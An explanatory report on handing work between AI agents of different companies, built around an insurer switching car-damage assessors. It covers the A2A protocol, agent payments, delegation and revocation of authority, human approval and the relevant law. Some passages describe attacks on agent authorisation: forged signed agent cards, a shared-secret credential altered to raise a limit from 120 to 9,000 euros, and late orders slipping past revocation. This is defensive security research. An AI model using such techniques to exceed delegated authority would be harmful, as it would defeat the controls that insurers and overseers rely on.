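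In the switching rule, the cost of compensation is part of H, the cost of the handover. The insurer's expected net gain in the numerical example was 33 euros per switched case, so a single cancellation fee of 40 euros would turn that gain into a loss.

### Finding a new assessor and believing its card

So far, the insurer has known both assessors. To choose one it didn't know, it would first have to search for candidates. A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes registries that software can search by skill or provider, but the specification does not prescribe a common interface for them. Google Cloud's registry has its own interface and permissions, so software written for it will not automatically work with another company's. API Evangelist (2026) built a searchable catalogue of agent cards after noticing that the A2A documentation recommends such catalogues but leaves others to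 create them.

Several groups are working on the gap. AGNTCY's *AI Catalog over Directory* (2026) presents a catalogue format and a read-only interface for searching within and across registries. An Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, surveys the competing methods of discovery, including four that rely on the domain-name system alone. Two documents on A2A's own plans are less definite, and neither gives a design. The roadmap that A2A Protocol (2026) updated on 10 March does not mention registries. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists a "consolidation of efforts for registry" and an interoperability specification as planned work.

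If a search does find an unfamiliar assessor, its card may declare no login requirement, because that field is optional. The assessor must check each request against the requirements it has declared, but if it has declared none, it has no dependable way to tell the insurer from an impostor who asks it to cancel the claim. The insurer's software should in turn check the assessor's web certificate, which ties the connection to a domain name but doesn't show that the assessor is licensed to assess cars.

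The card may also carry a digital signature, but this is optional. To check it, the software converts the card into a standard form, obtains the signer's public key and tests whether the signature matches. A match shows that the holder of the key signed this card and that nobody has altered it since. The software must still establish whose key it is. A signature may include a web address for the key, so a fraudster could sign a card, publish the matching key on his own website and pass the test. A list of trusted keys would prevent this, but somebody has to compile it, and the insurer is then close to having an approved pool again.

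A genuine company can also exaggerate what its agent can do in a card it signs. If a card advertises assessments of electric vehicles, a valid signature proves that the company made the claim but gives the insurer no evidence that the agent can do the work. In the specification, a skill is largely descriptive and covers what the agent is "likely to succeed at".

### What counts as assessed

The second assessor is reporting on its own work when it marks its task as completed. A2A has no "accepted" state and no operation for the insurer to accept or refuse a result. To refuse an estimate, the insurer has to send a new message, and the correction normally becomes a new task because a completed task cannot restart. The core data format has no field for whether that correction costs extra.

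A2A also does not settle what "assessed" means. One company may use the word when its software has processed the photographs, and another only after a mechanic has inspected the car. But the insurer can ask for an answer in a particular form. In an example from the specification, a client requests a list of support tickets and attaches a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it wants. With a similar schema, the insurer's software could reject an estimate that lacked a total, but it could not tell from the schema whether the total includes tax or whether the assessor will stand by it.

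Companies can fill these gaps together by writing an extension, which adds data or functions to A2A under a published identifier. An assessor can make an extension compulsory and must then refuse clients that do not support it. A group of insurers and assessors could write one for damage claims. It might define each stage of an assessment, include the logbook and add a message for accepting or refusing the result. People would still design it, but once for a whole industry instead of for each pair of companies.

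The March roadmap supports extensions in general and promotes tools that test whether an agent follows the protocol. It contains no plans for shared industry vocabularies or acceptance tests, so an agent could pass every protocol test and still overlook the bent axle.

### Paying for the work

The core of A2A has no payment step. One candidate for the job is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. It adds payment to an ordinary web request and takes its name from 402, a web status code that means "payment required". Suppose the claims service wants to buy a report on the car's accident history for the equivalent of two euros. A typical purchase has five steps:

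1. The claims service requests the report.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402, the price, the digital currency it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The claims service signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server checks the signature and the available funds, often through an intermediary called a facilitator.
5. The server prepares the report, submits the payment to a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and returns the report with a record of the payment.

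x402 is attractive for purchases from strangers because the buyer needs a funded digital wallet but no account with the seller. The blockchain records that one address paid another, but not what the server sent back. A dishonest seller could collect the money and return an empty page, and the basic exchange has no step in which the buyer confirms receipt or claims a refund. The seller also takes a risk, because the buyer's funds may be gone by the time the server submits the payment.

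Both sides can probably accept that for a two-euro lookup. The model suits a three-day assessment poorly, because the payment accompanies a single request and the estimate comes much later. x402 also has no rule for dividing the fee between the two assessors if the insurer pays on Monday and switches assessors on Wednesday.

A402, a research proposal from March 2026, would make payment and delivery depend on each other. The buyer puts money into a payment channel, which lets two parties make many payments and record only the outcome on the blockchain. The seller runs its service on protected hardware that can attest to which program it ran. A cryptographic exchange links the seller's payment to the release of the result, so that neither can go through without the other. This would deal with the empty page. The result could still be wrong, because proof that a program ran as agreed does not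 show that its output is correct. The hardware also cannot attest to physical events, such as an inspector turning up at the garage.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a person has authorised, to show whether an agent had permission to pay. One type covers a specific purchase at a specific price, and another sets the conditions under which an agent may buy something while the person is away. In a dispute, the merchant and the card company can compare the purchase with the mandate. The first version, from September 2025, was limited to payments such as card purchases with the person present, so it would not have covered a claims service that pays a garage overnight. Even with a mandate as evidence of consent, the insurer would still have to check the garage's estimate.

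### How the specifications measure up to the seven conditions

The specifications meet none of the seven conditions in full. They meet five in part and leave two to others.

| Condition | Met? | What the specifications provide | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a description of the case | In part | Message formats, structured data and schemas | Agreed meanings for terms such as "assessed" |
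| Finding and identifying a provider | In part | A card at a fixed address and optional signatures | A common way to search registries, trusted keys and records of past work |
| Passing on and withdrawing authority | In part | A task state for requesting permission, and AP2's mandates for payments | Credentials and a way to revoke them |
| Testing the result at an affordable cost | No | Only the provider's own report that the task is complete | The test and the right to refuse |
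| Moving the case state | In part | Message history, and artifacts that could hold a logbook | A duty to keep the logbook and a common format for it |
| Settling terms, payment and liability | In part | Payment through x402 or AP2 | Contracts, refunds and rules on who bears a loss |
| Having a substitute with spare capacity | No | A provider can reject a task, and the card it shows to logged-in clients may list usage limits | Reserved capacity and someone to pay for it |

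With an approved pool, the insurer's staff could fill most of these gaps in advance. They could obtain credentials from five assessors, agree on a logbook and a fee for unfinished work, and test each connection for duplicate bookings. A2A's existing operations would then be enough to move a claim from one assessor to another without an engineer, provided the insurer could revoke the first assessor's authority. With open selection, the software would have to find all of this already in place at a company the insurer had never dealt with.

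## Authority, records and the power to stop a chain of operators

A claims service can pass on only the authority that somebody at the insurer has given it. A2A relies on other systems to grant and withdraw that authority, and researchers published several designs for such systems in 2026.

In a variant of the dented-car claim, a claims manager lets the claims service approve repairs of up to 1,500 euros per claim. At 10:00 on Monday, the service lets an assessment company approve up to 800 euros of repairs on this claim for 48 hours. At 15:00, the assessor lets a third company, a parts buyer, order up to 300 euros of parts for the same car. The parts buyer's authority has to end by 10:00 on Wednesday, because the assessor's own authority expires then.

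Each grant has a scope (which claim, which actions and how much money), an end time and a depth, which is the number of further times the authority may be passed on. The insurer sets the assessor's depth at one, so the assessor may hire the parts buyer, but the parts buyer may not hire anyone. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) allows for all three limits. In its framework, a grant can also depend on a condition, such as the region in which the agent operates, or on approval by several people.

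Each operator in the chain may pass on no more authority than it received, a rule security engineers call attenuation. Without it, an assessor authorised to spend 800 euros could let its subcontractor spend 5,000. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do while they run, treats a request for wider authority as malformed, as a booking system would treat a date in a thirteenth month.

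Software can easily compare amounts and dates, but it needs a definition to tell whether "arrange a hire car" falls within "manage the repair". Ibrahim and Li leave such definitions to the people who write the policy for each field.

Attenuation also has a gap, because it compares each grant with the one above it but not with those beside it. If the assessor approved 800 euros of work at the garage and the parts buyer ordered 300 euros of parts, they would together commit 1,100 euros without either exceeding its own limit. To prevent this, one system has to keep a running total for the claim.

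### Looking authority up or carrying it along

When the parts buyer places an order, the supplier needs a way to check that the buyer has the authority to do so. The supplier can look this up in a central record, or the buyer can present a credential that contains the proof.

Ibrahim and Li use a central record organised as a graph of people, agents, delegations and files. Before an agent opens a file, the system checks that a chain of valid delegations connects the agent to a person who may open that file herself. The agent must also have an active session in the right part of the organisation. If someone removes a delegation from the graph, the next check fails for every agent that has no other valid chain.

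The framework comes with a proof that, under stated conditions, no agent can gain access without such a chain. Its speed was tested on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest test, but a minority of slow checks raised the average to as much as 2.2 times what it was without delegation. These results make the framework practical within one company. However, the design assumes a central trust domain that all the agents can reach, and the tests did not include independent companies that keep their own records.

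In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) instead puts the proof in a credential. The insurer would sign a first block of data that sets the scope, budget, maximum depth and expiry time. The assessor would add a second block, signed with its own key, that names the parts buyer, narrows the limits and gives the purpose. A supplier could then check every signature and limit without contacting the insurer. After the work, the parts buyer could add a block recording the result and its cost.

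Prakash implemented the design in two programming languages and ran 600 attack attempts against it, all of which failed. Checking a credential took less than a millisecond, even after five delegations. Because he chose the attacks himself, the result is good evidence that the software enforces its own rules but weaker evidence that it would stop other attacks. He also compares his design with earlier ones on seven properties, but these do not include revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires.

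His design gives each company its own signing key. This matters because, with some older credentials, everyone who can check a credential holds the secret needed to forge one. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a shared secret of this kind in a simulated medical reimbursement among four parties over A2A. The hospital's agent, which held the secret legitimately, raised the authorised maximum from 120 to 9,000 euros, and the altered request passed the checks.

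Their prototype did better against 15 other attacks, rejecting 14. It accepted a delegation to which they had added permission to approve reimbursements, because the software checked that the right companies appeared in the right order but not whether any company had received more authority than the one before it. Donno and colleagues point out that an attacker without the secret could not have used this gap to get a false claim through the whole system. Still, a supplier that verifies every signature in a chain but never compares the limits could accept a 5,000-euro order from a company entitled to spend 300 euros.

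### Switching assessors on Tuesday afternoon

At 16:00 on Tuesday, the insurer decides to replace the first assessor, whose authority has 18 hours left. Some permissions must end immediately, while others must stay in force.

| Permission | What happens at the switch | Who has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The claims service may approve up to 1,500 euros | It continues, less whatever the first assessor has committed | The insurer's own systems |
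| The first assessor may approve up to 800 euros | It ends | The assessor, the garage and any other seller that accepts its approvals |
| The parts buyer may order up to 300 euros of parts | It ends, unless the second assessor hires the same company | The parts buyer and its suppliers |
| Both companies may open the photographs and policy terms | It ends, apart from any records the law lets them keep | Whoever runs the systems that store the files |
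| Both companies may report on the claim | It continues until they have accounted for everything they did | The claims service, which must go on accepting reports |

The driver also has to know whom to call. The sellers are the easiest to forget, but it matters most that they know about the notice, because an assessor that ignores it can do little harm if the garage no longer accepts its approvals.

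The insurer may never have heard of the parts buyer, which the assessor hired, but it can still revoke the buyer's authority in AgentCap and in *NostrAgent* (2026), an identity and delegation system for agents. Whoever receives a request follows the chain back towards its source and rejects the request if any link is no longer valid. The insurer therefore only has to withdraw the assessor's grant, provided that the supplier performs the check and can see the withdrawal.

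The second assessor might use the same parts buyer, and a simple cascade would then wrongly cut the buyer off. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines who should lose authority when one company withdraws a single delegation. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a valid chain connects to an original source of authority in the network G, and let e be the withdrawn delegation. The agents to cut off are those in reach(G) but not in reach(G − e). If the second assessor has also authorised the parts buyer, the buyer is in both sets and keeps working.

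Two common methods of cancelling authority fail here. Cancelling everything below the first assessor would also cut the parts buyer off from its new job. Cancelling only what appears in the insurer's own records would leave the parts buyer with its authority even when it should lose it. Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of agent workflows and found agents with more than one source of authority in 13 of the 25 configurations they tried. The sample is too small to estimate how common shared agents are in business, but it shows that ordinary development tools produce them.

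Software also has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If both assessors dismiss the parts buyer at once and the software checks each withdrawal separately, it may find the other assessor's delegation still in place each time and fail to cut anyone off.

Even when the parts buyer rightly keeps its authority, an unfinished order from the first assessor should not automatically continue under the second assessor's grant. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) require an explicit step that attaches such work to a current source of authority that is sufficient by itself. Without that step, the withdrawn authority would in effect remain in force under the second assessor's grant.

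The insurer must also decide how much the second assessor may spend. Suppose its system keeps the running total for the claim, which the claims manager has limited to 1,500 euros. The first assessor's side could still use its full 800 euros, so the insurer can safely grant the second assessor only 700 until it knows that the old approvals have stopped. If the garage and the suppliers confirm that the first assessor's side has committed 200 euros and that they will accept nothing more from it, the second assessor can have up to 1,300.

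### When the parts buyer is offline

Suppose the parts buyer loses its connection at 14:00 on Tuesday, with an order for a 300-euro door panel waiting to go out. The notice of withdrawal can't reach it. When the connection returns at 20:00, its software sends the order before reading any messages. A supplier that checks only signatures and expiry times will accept the order, since the credential is valid until Wednesday morning, but one that checks the current status with the insurer will refuse it.

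The supplier might be unable to reach the insurer either. An Internet-Draft by King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, recommends deciding in advance what to do. A company could refuse a credential whose status it cannot check when the stakes are high, and accept it, log the decision and check later when they are lower. The draft expired in September 2026, and Internet-Drafts are not binding, so the insurer would have to put such a rule into its agreements with suppliers.

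Notice that authority has been withdrawn takes time to arrive, even when every system is online. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates a compromised payment agent at the top of a three-level chain in a bank. Agents further down could still carry out operations before the withdrawal reached them.

The case is harder if the order reached the supplier's queue before the parts buyer went offline, because withdrawing the credential does not remove the order from the queue. Zhu and Wang show that the order could still go through after the insurer received a successful reply to its cancellation, revoked the credential and saw the assessor's program shut down. In three of their test runs, software either only cancelled the work or only withdrew authority at its source, and an action scheduled earlier still took effect. The action did not take effect in runs where the system that would carry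 it out also refused the old authority, which they call installing a fence. The tests cover a small set of constructed cases, so they demonstrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it matters.

In the repair chain, the fences belong at the garage, the parts supplier and the account that pays them. If any of these can neither refuse late requests nor report what it has accepted, Zhu and Wang would have the insurer record the state of the old authority as "indeterminate". It remains indeterminate even after the credential expires at 10:00 on Wednesday, because an order that the supplier accepted on Tuesday may still be binding. The insurer should therefore keep money in reserve until the supplier reports.

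Shorter-lived authority would reduce the exposure. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which stay valid only while the party that granted them keeps proving it is still active. If the first assessor had to send this proof every 15 minutes and the insurer could make the assessor stop sending it, the parts buyer's authority would lapse after roughly 15 minutes instead of 18 hours. But a brief outage at the assessor would also halt honest work by all its subcontractors.

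A compulsory delay also gives a withdrawal time to arrive. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose one for larger actions by agents that spend money through a digital wallet. Under their assumptions, a withdrawal sent before the waiting period begins takes effect before the action can go ahead. An insurer could similarly hold every parts order above 250 euros for an hour. That would have stopped the door panel order, but it would also delay every legitimate order above that price.

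### What one organisation can no longer do alone

How far the insurer can enforce any of this depends on what binds the companies together. The table sets out Reid and colleagues' three governance tiers and applies them to the parts buyer in the last column.

| Tier | What the agents have in common | Basis for trust | How the insurer can stop the parts buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls all of them | The organisation knows where each agent comes from | Shut it down |
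| Federated governance | Several organisations follow one rulebook | The rulebook and whoever runs it vouch for members | Invoke the rules, which may require members to honour a withdrawal |
| Open environment | No authority covers them all | Each side verifies the other or does not trust it | Refuse its requests and ask others to do the same |

The tiers are cumulative, so an insurer that joins a federation keeps the risks of its own agents and adds those of companies with different incentives. In an open environment, participants can adopt common standards, but nobody can compel the others to follow them. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to deploy its agents there, but subcontracting can also bring it into one. If the insurer and the assessor share a rulebook that the parts buyer has never signed, the insurer depends on an agent in an open environment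 without having decided to.

AgentCap requires each delegation to match a rule stating which types of agent may delegate to which others. The insurer could therefore allow its assessors to delegate only to members of the same federation. A depth limit alone would not achieve this, since it restricts the number of subcontractors in the chain but not who they are.

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that multi-agent systems strain: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. In a chain of companies, the insurer needs the other companies' help with all four.

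Attribution means establishing whose actions caused an outcome. If the garage fits the wrong door panel, the insurer's records end with the grant to the assessor, and the rest of the explanation is in the logs of the assessor, the parts buyer and the supplier. King and colleagues would require each of them to log the time, the agent, the person or company it acted for, the chain of delegation and the decision, and they recommend storing the logs in a form that reveals tampering. Such records could prove that the assessor authorised the order but might not identify a single culprit, because the assessor may have described the car correctly by its own conventions and the parts buyer may have read the description correctly by different ones.

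The insurer can decide what authority it grants to the assessor but cannot enforce the limits at every later step. It relies on the assessor to grant narrower authority to the next operator and on suppliers to refuse requests that exceed it. A rulebook could require both and set a deadline for acting when authority is withdrawn.

Oversight requires people who can see what the agents are doing, understand it and intervene. The insurer can see the messages between the assessor and the parts buyer only if one of them agrees to share them. Even with access, somebody would have to make sense of the messages, and their volume grows with the number of agents. A more realistic arrangement is for each company to report certain events, such as every new subcontractor and every commitment above 200 euros.

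Evaluation, or checking that a system is fit for its purpose, becomes harder because the insurer can't test the whole chain by testing its own part. It can send sample claims to the assessor's system before admitting the assessor. But the assessor may later install a new model or hire a different parts buyer, and the earlier results would no longer describe the chain. The insurer needs notice of such changes and the right to test again. Joint tests also matter because, according to Reid and colleagues, some failures appear only when agents interact.

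### Whether a person should approve the handover

Some designs involve a person when authority leaves the company. King and colleagues note that delegation to a third-party agent may require the user's explicit consent or a new login. Ibrahim and Li's group delegation goes further by making a grant valid only after several people have approved it.

One argument for compulsory approval is that a person can notice problems the rules don't cover. For example, they might know that the proposed second assessor has the same owner as the one that just failed. Approval also separates the power to propose a handover from the power to complete it, a safeguard companies have long used for large payments. It also ensures that an identifiable person decided to move the claim.

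Reid and colleagues, by contrast, argue that failures among agents can spread faster than people can intervene, and that oversight becomes overloaded when it depends on escalating problems at human speed. They want oversight to shift towards operational guardrails and controls that scale. On this view, a person who confirms hundreds of handovers a day is no longer really deciding anything, and should set limits in advance and define when the software must stop.

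Approving every change of provider is more practical than approving every grant of authority. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month and switches provider in one case out of twenty. Approving those 500 switches at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly half of one employee's month. If each claim also involved two grants of authority, approving them all at two minutes each, which is hardly enough time to read the file, would take about 667 hours, the work of more than four full-time employees.

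Averages also don't show the workload on the worst day. If an assessor with 2,000 open claims goes out of business, ten minutes per claim adds up to 333 hours. Ten people would need more than four working days to get through them while drivers waited for their cars. A manager could approve the whole transfer in one decision, but she would be judging the replacement company rather than the individual claims.

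Limits set beforehand work better in that situation because they do not depend on anyone paying attention. The insurer could cap each assessor's outstanding authority at 200,000 euros, which is 250 claims at 800 euros each. It could also make the software pause if more than 50 claims are transferred within an hour. The cap limits the loss even if every decision is wrong. The pause is less reliable because it would stop a runaway program but would also delay the rescue of 2,000 drivers until someone lifted it.

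For ordinary switches within an approved pool, limits and stopping rules are therefore the better main protection. Approval is worth requiring where a spending limit cannot contain the harm, as when a car is about to be scrapped, or where nobody at the insurer has examined the proposed operator. Even then, the reviewer needs more than the power to approve or refuse, because if the software that chose the new assessor also writes the summary she reads, she may see only the reasons in the assessor's favour.

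To test whether its reviewers are still judging each handover, an insurer can add a few deliberately faulty ones to the queue, such as one to a company whose licence has expired. If the reviewers approve most of them, their approval is a formality, and the insurer should give them fewer cases and more time for each.

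## Contracts, data protection, outsourcing rules and liability

An insurer can decide how closely people supervise a handover, within legal limits. The law seldom forbids software to move a claim to a new company. More often, it requires someone to have assessed the company, agreed written terms with it or recorded its name beforehand. The main question for each rule is whether people can meet it once for a whole pool of assessors or must repeat the work for every company they add.

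### Whether software can bind the insurer

On Wednesday, the claims service offers the dented-car claim to the second assessor, whose system accepts it for a fee of 120 euros. Nobody at either company reads the exchange. In the United States, the two companies would still have a contract. Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), written for individual states to enact, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, and the law that ordinarily governs that kind of contract determines its terms. *Automated Transactions*, from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, gives that state's version.

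Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* has the same rule for two electronic agents. Every state except New York has enacted the Act, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule that also applies in New York. An electronic agent is any program that acts without a person's review, so the term covers both a simple ordering system from 1999 and a language model.

The rule therefore requires no new human work when the insurer adds an assessor. But a valid contract can still leave out terms the insurer needs. If the two programs agree only on a fee and a deadline, a court will fill the gaps with general law, which may not entitle the insurer to the inspector's notes.

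The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a newer international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under it, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no person reviewed its formation. The companies can agree on a procedure for attributing automated messages. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide gives the rejection of an insurance claim as one example of an automated action with legal effect.

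Under an optional article, a company cannot rely on an action by another company's automated system if the other company could not reasonably have expected the action and the first company knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. If a fault made the claims service accept a fee of 12,000 euros for a 120-euro assessment, the assessor probably could not enforce it, but if the service had accepted 160 euros, the insurer would probably have to pay.

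Courts have already decided such cases under ordinary law. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to undo cryptocurrency trades that a program had made at roughly 250 times the market price. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known and found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on whose knowledge counts when software acts, but left the question to judges.

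No state appears to have enacted the Model Law yet. A status overview by UNCITRAL (2026), dated 1 September, has no column for it, but states report enactments voluntarily, so one could be missing. By comparison, more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time the newer text appeared. The Commonwealth may speed up enactment. According to Atkinson (2026), it adopted a Model Law on Digital Trade for its 56 member countries in September 2025. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the text is meant to help members adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws, including the one on automated contracting. Because this text is also only a model, each parliament would still have to legislate.

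Enactment would remove doubts about validity but would not supply the missing terms. UNCITRAL's guide describes how companies obtain those terms by signing a framework contract or accepting a platform's rules, which can settle attribution, liability and disclosure for all later transactions. During the drafting, automated contracting was used mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and for those under such frameworks. The practice that the drafters found resembles an approved pool much more than open selection.

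With a framework, the insurer's lawyers write the terms once and each new assessor signs them. Standard terms for a whole market would reduce this work further. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* is a project to draft such terms, run with UNCITRAL until March 2027. Systems belonging to two companies with no previous dealings could then agree to a known text instead of improvising one, provided both companies had authorised their software to accept it.

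### What data protection does to a switch made in seconds

The claim file contains the driver's name, her address and photographs of her car, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The insurer is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. An assessor that works on the insurer's instructions is a *processor*, and the parts buyer it hires is a sub-processor. An assessor that used the data for its own purposes would also be a controller, and different rules would apply to it.

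Under *Article 28 Processor* (2016), a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of lawful and secure handling. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. This authorisation can be specific, for one named company, or general. If it is general, the processor must tell the controller about every intended addition or replacement, so that the controller can object. The UK's version, *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, also gives the controller an opportunity to object.

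The contract has to set the length of the notice period because the Regulation does not. Suppose the insurer and the first assessor have agreed on 30 days. At 14:00 on Tuesday, the assessor's software selects a replacement for its parts buyer.

1. The software checks whether the new parts buyer is on the list that the insurer has authorised. If it is, and its contract with the assessor is already in place, the file can move within seconds.
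2. If the company is not on the list, the software sends the insurer a notice that identifies the company and describes what it will do with the data.
3. The insurer checks the company's guarantees and may object. The file has to wait.
4. The insurer approves the company early, or the 30 days pass without an objection.
5. The assessor and the parts buyer conclude a written contract that gives the buyer the same data protection duties as the assessor has. An electronic document is enough.
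6. The file moves, and the old parts buyer returns or deletes its copy.

The same technical switch can take a few seconds or a month, depending on work people did earlier. While it waits, the assessor could itself order the door panel. It could also send the new company an order with only a part number and the garage's address. That order would probably contain no personal data, and sending less data is the simplest way to keep some switches fast.

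When the insurer itself replaces the assessor, the notice procedure does not apply, because the insurer is the controller and is making the choice. It must still have sufficient guarantees from the new assessor and a written contract with it. The insurer can arrange both in advance for each assessor in its pool, but software that engaged an assessor from outside the pool would have to arrange them before sending the first photograph.

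Article 28 does not explicitly require a human to give the authorisation. An insurer could therefore write rules that approve any company with a particular certificate, and the GDPR lets approved certification count as evidence of sufficient guarantees. It is less clear how far this would satisfy a regulator. In an October 2024 opinion, the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, concluded that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every sub-processor readily available at all times. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Adopts Opinion on Processors and Guidelines on Legitimate Interests*, the board also concluded that the final decision on each sub-processor, and the responsibility for verifying its guarantees, remain with the controller.

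IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains* points out that low risk may reduce how thorough a check must be but does not remove the duty to check. Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law* reads the opinion as rejecting the common practice of signing a data processing agreement and then considering the matter closed. Admission to a pool would then need periodic renewal. An automated rule might handle a parts buyer that sees only a name and delivery address, but it would be harder to defend for a company that receives medical reports after an accident.

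Standard documents can shorten the legal work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021), which remains in force, provides clauses for contracts between controllers and processors. One option gives general authorisation based on an agreed list and leaves the notice period for the parties to fill in. An optional "docking clause" lets another company join an existing contract by completing the annexes and signing, if all the parties agree. A sixth assessor could join a pool of five this way without a new contract, but someone would still have to assess that company.

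Article 28 also helps with recovering case state, because it requires a processor to return or delete personal data, as the controller chooses, when its services end. The assessor's note that it promised the driver a courtesy car is personal data, so the insurer has a legal claim to it. That claim is little help on Wednesday afternoon, while the assessor is not answering.

### Outsourcing rules for insurers and banks

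Financial companies have further duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Articles 28 to 30 govern digital and data services that a firm obtains from outside companies on an ongoing basis. An automated assessment system that handles the insurer's claims every day would probably count as such a service, but a single vehicle report probably would not. If the assessor's main contribution is its inspectors' work, the outsourcing rules in Solvency II, the EU's insurance law, may matter more. They require an insurer to notify its supervisor before outsourcing a critical or important function.

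Some of DORA's duties are easier to share across a pool than others.

| Duty | What the insurer can do once for the pool | What it must do for each assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Assess before signing | Write the method and the questionnaire | Investigate the company, its conflicts of interest and how easily the insurer could replace it |
| Include mandatory terms | Draft a standard contract | Fill in the services, locations and service levels, and sign |
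| Keep a register of contracts | Build the register | Add an entry and, for a critical or important function, inform the supervisor of the planned contract |
| Prepare an exit | Name the other members as substitutes | Plan and test how to leave this company |

DORA requires firms to plan an exit from services that support critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, compliance or continuity of service. For an insurer, claims handling could well qualify. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test the plan sufficiently. Insurers therefore have to do some of the preparation that fast switching needs. But a company that software finds only on the day of the failure could hardly count as an alternative the insurer had identified in its plan.

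For these functions, the contract must also require the departing provider to keep working during a transition period. That helps if the insurer leaves an assessor because of its prices, but the first assessor in the example has vanished and cannot keep working.

Article 29 requires firms to consider concentration, including several contracts with closely connected providers and long subcontracting chains. The insurer's assessment should therefore cover any computing supplier that its main and reserve assessors share.

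Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/532, which entered into force in July 2025, sets separate rules for subcontracting. An assessor that supports a critical or important function must notify the insurer of material changes to its subcontractors. It may make those changes only after the insurer has approved them or let the notice period pass without objecting. The procedure resembles the one for sub-processors, and one message could start both. The insurer would still have to assess data protection and reliability separately, because a parts buyer may protect personal data well but be too unreliable for urgent orders.

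Suppose, as an invented example, that a pool's shared documents take 100 hours to prepare and each company takes another 40 to assess and sign. A pool of five needs 300 hours, or 60 per member, and a sixth member adds only 40. An insurer whose software engaged 200 unfamiliar companies a year would need 8,000 hours on top of the shared work, which is about five full-time employees. Standard terms reduce the shared work, but the time spent assessing and signing will not fall much unless regulators accept assessments by certifiers or by software.

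American banking regulators take a more flexible approach. In guidance from June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency describe five stages in a bank's relationship with an outside company: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. The guidance does not have the force of law. The agencies suggest topics for the contract instead of prescribing clauses, and they expect more effort where the risk is greater. Banks may share due diligence through a consortium, but each remains responsible for deciding whether the results suit its own use of the provider.

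### The right to change cloud provider

The EU Data Act's chapter on switching, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a right to leave a provider of data processing services. These are mainly cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet.

Exercising this right can take weeks or months. A contract may require at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has up to 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Afterwards, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge for the costs of the switch until 12 January 2027, but may not charge for it from that date. If the insurer gave the full two months' notice on Wednesday, the ordinary procedure could take about three months, which is presumably too long for the driver to wait for her repair.

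Whether the chapter applies depends on what the assessor sells. A company that provides claims software through the cloud is probably covered, but one that supplies finished estimates is selling assessments, and using computers to produce them does not make it a cloud provider. Services built mostly to one customer's specifications are exempt from some of the duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed further relief for certain older contracts.

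The Data Act's right to export covers data that the customer entered or generated by using the service, except the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. In the dented-car claim, the insurer could export the photographs, the messages and perhaps the half-written estimate. The Act does not transfer the garage booking or the promise of a courtesy car, and it does not require the second assessor to accept the claim. It leaves the companies to arrange these themselves.

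The Act prescribes the terms of this right, so nobody has to negotiate it separately with each provider. An engineer may still have to make the exported file readable to the next system.

### When the second assessor inherits a mistake

In a variant of the example, the first assessor studies the photographs before it disappears and records that the axle is undamaged. The second assessor copies this finding into its estimate, and the insurer approves a 900-euro repair. But the axle is bent. It breaks two months later, and the car injures a cyclist.

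| Who claims against whom | Likely basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The driver against the insurer | The insurance policy | The policy may promise to pay for repairs without promising that the car is safe |
| The insurer against the second assessor | The contract for the estimate | The assessor may have been entitled to rely on the finding it received |
| The insurer against the first assessor | The contract for the work already done | A limit on liability, or insolvency |
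| The second assessor against the first | Negligence, as they have no contract with each other | Many legal systems restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial |
| The cyclist against any of the companies | Negligence or product liability | Finding out which company caused the accident, and proving it |

UNCITRAL's Model Law would settle only the preliminary question of whose software produced each message, and it expressly leaves liability to other law. UETA's third rule has much the same effect.

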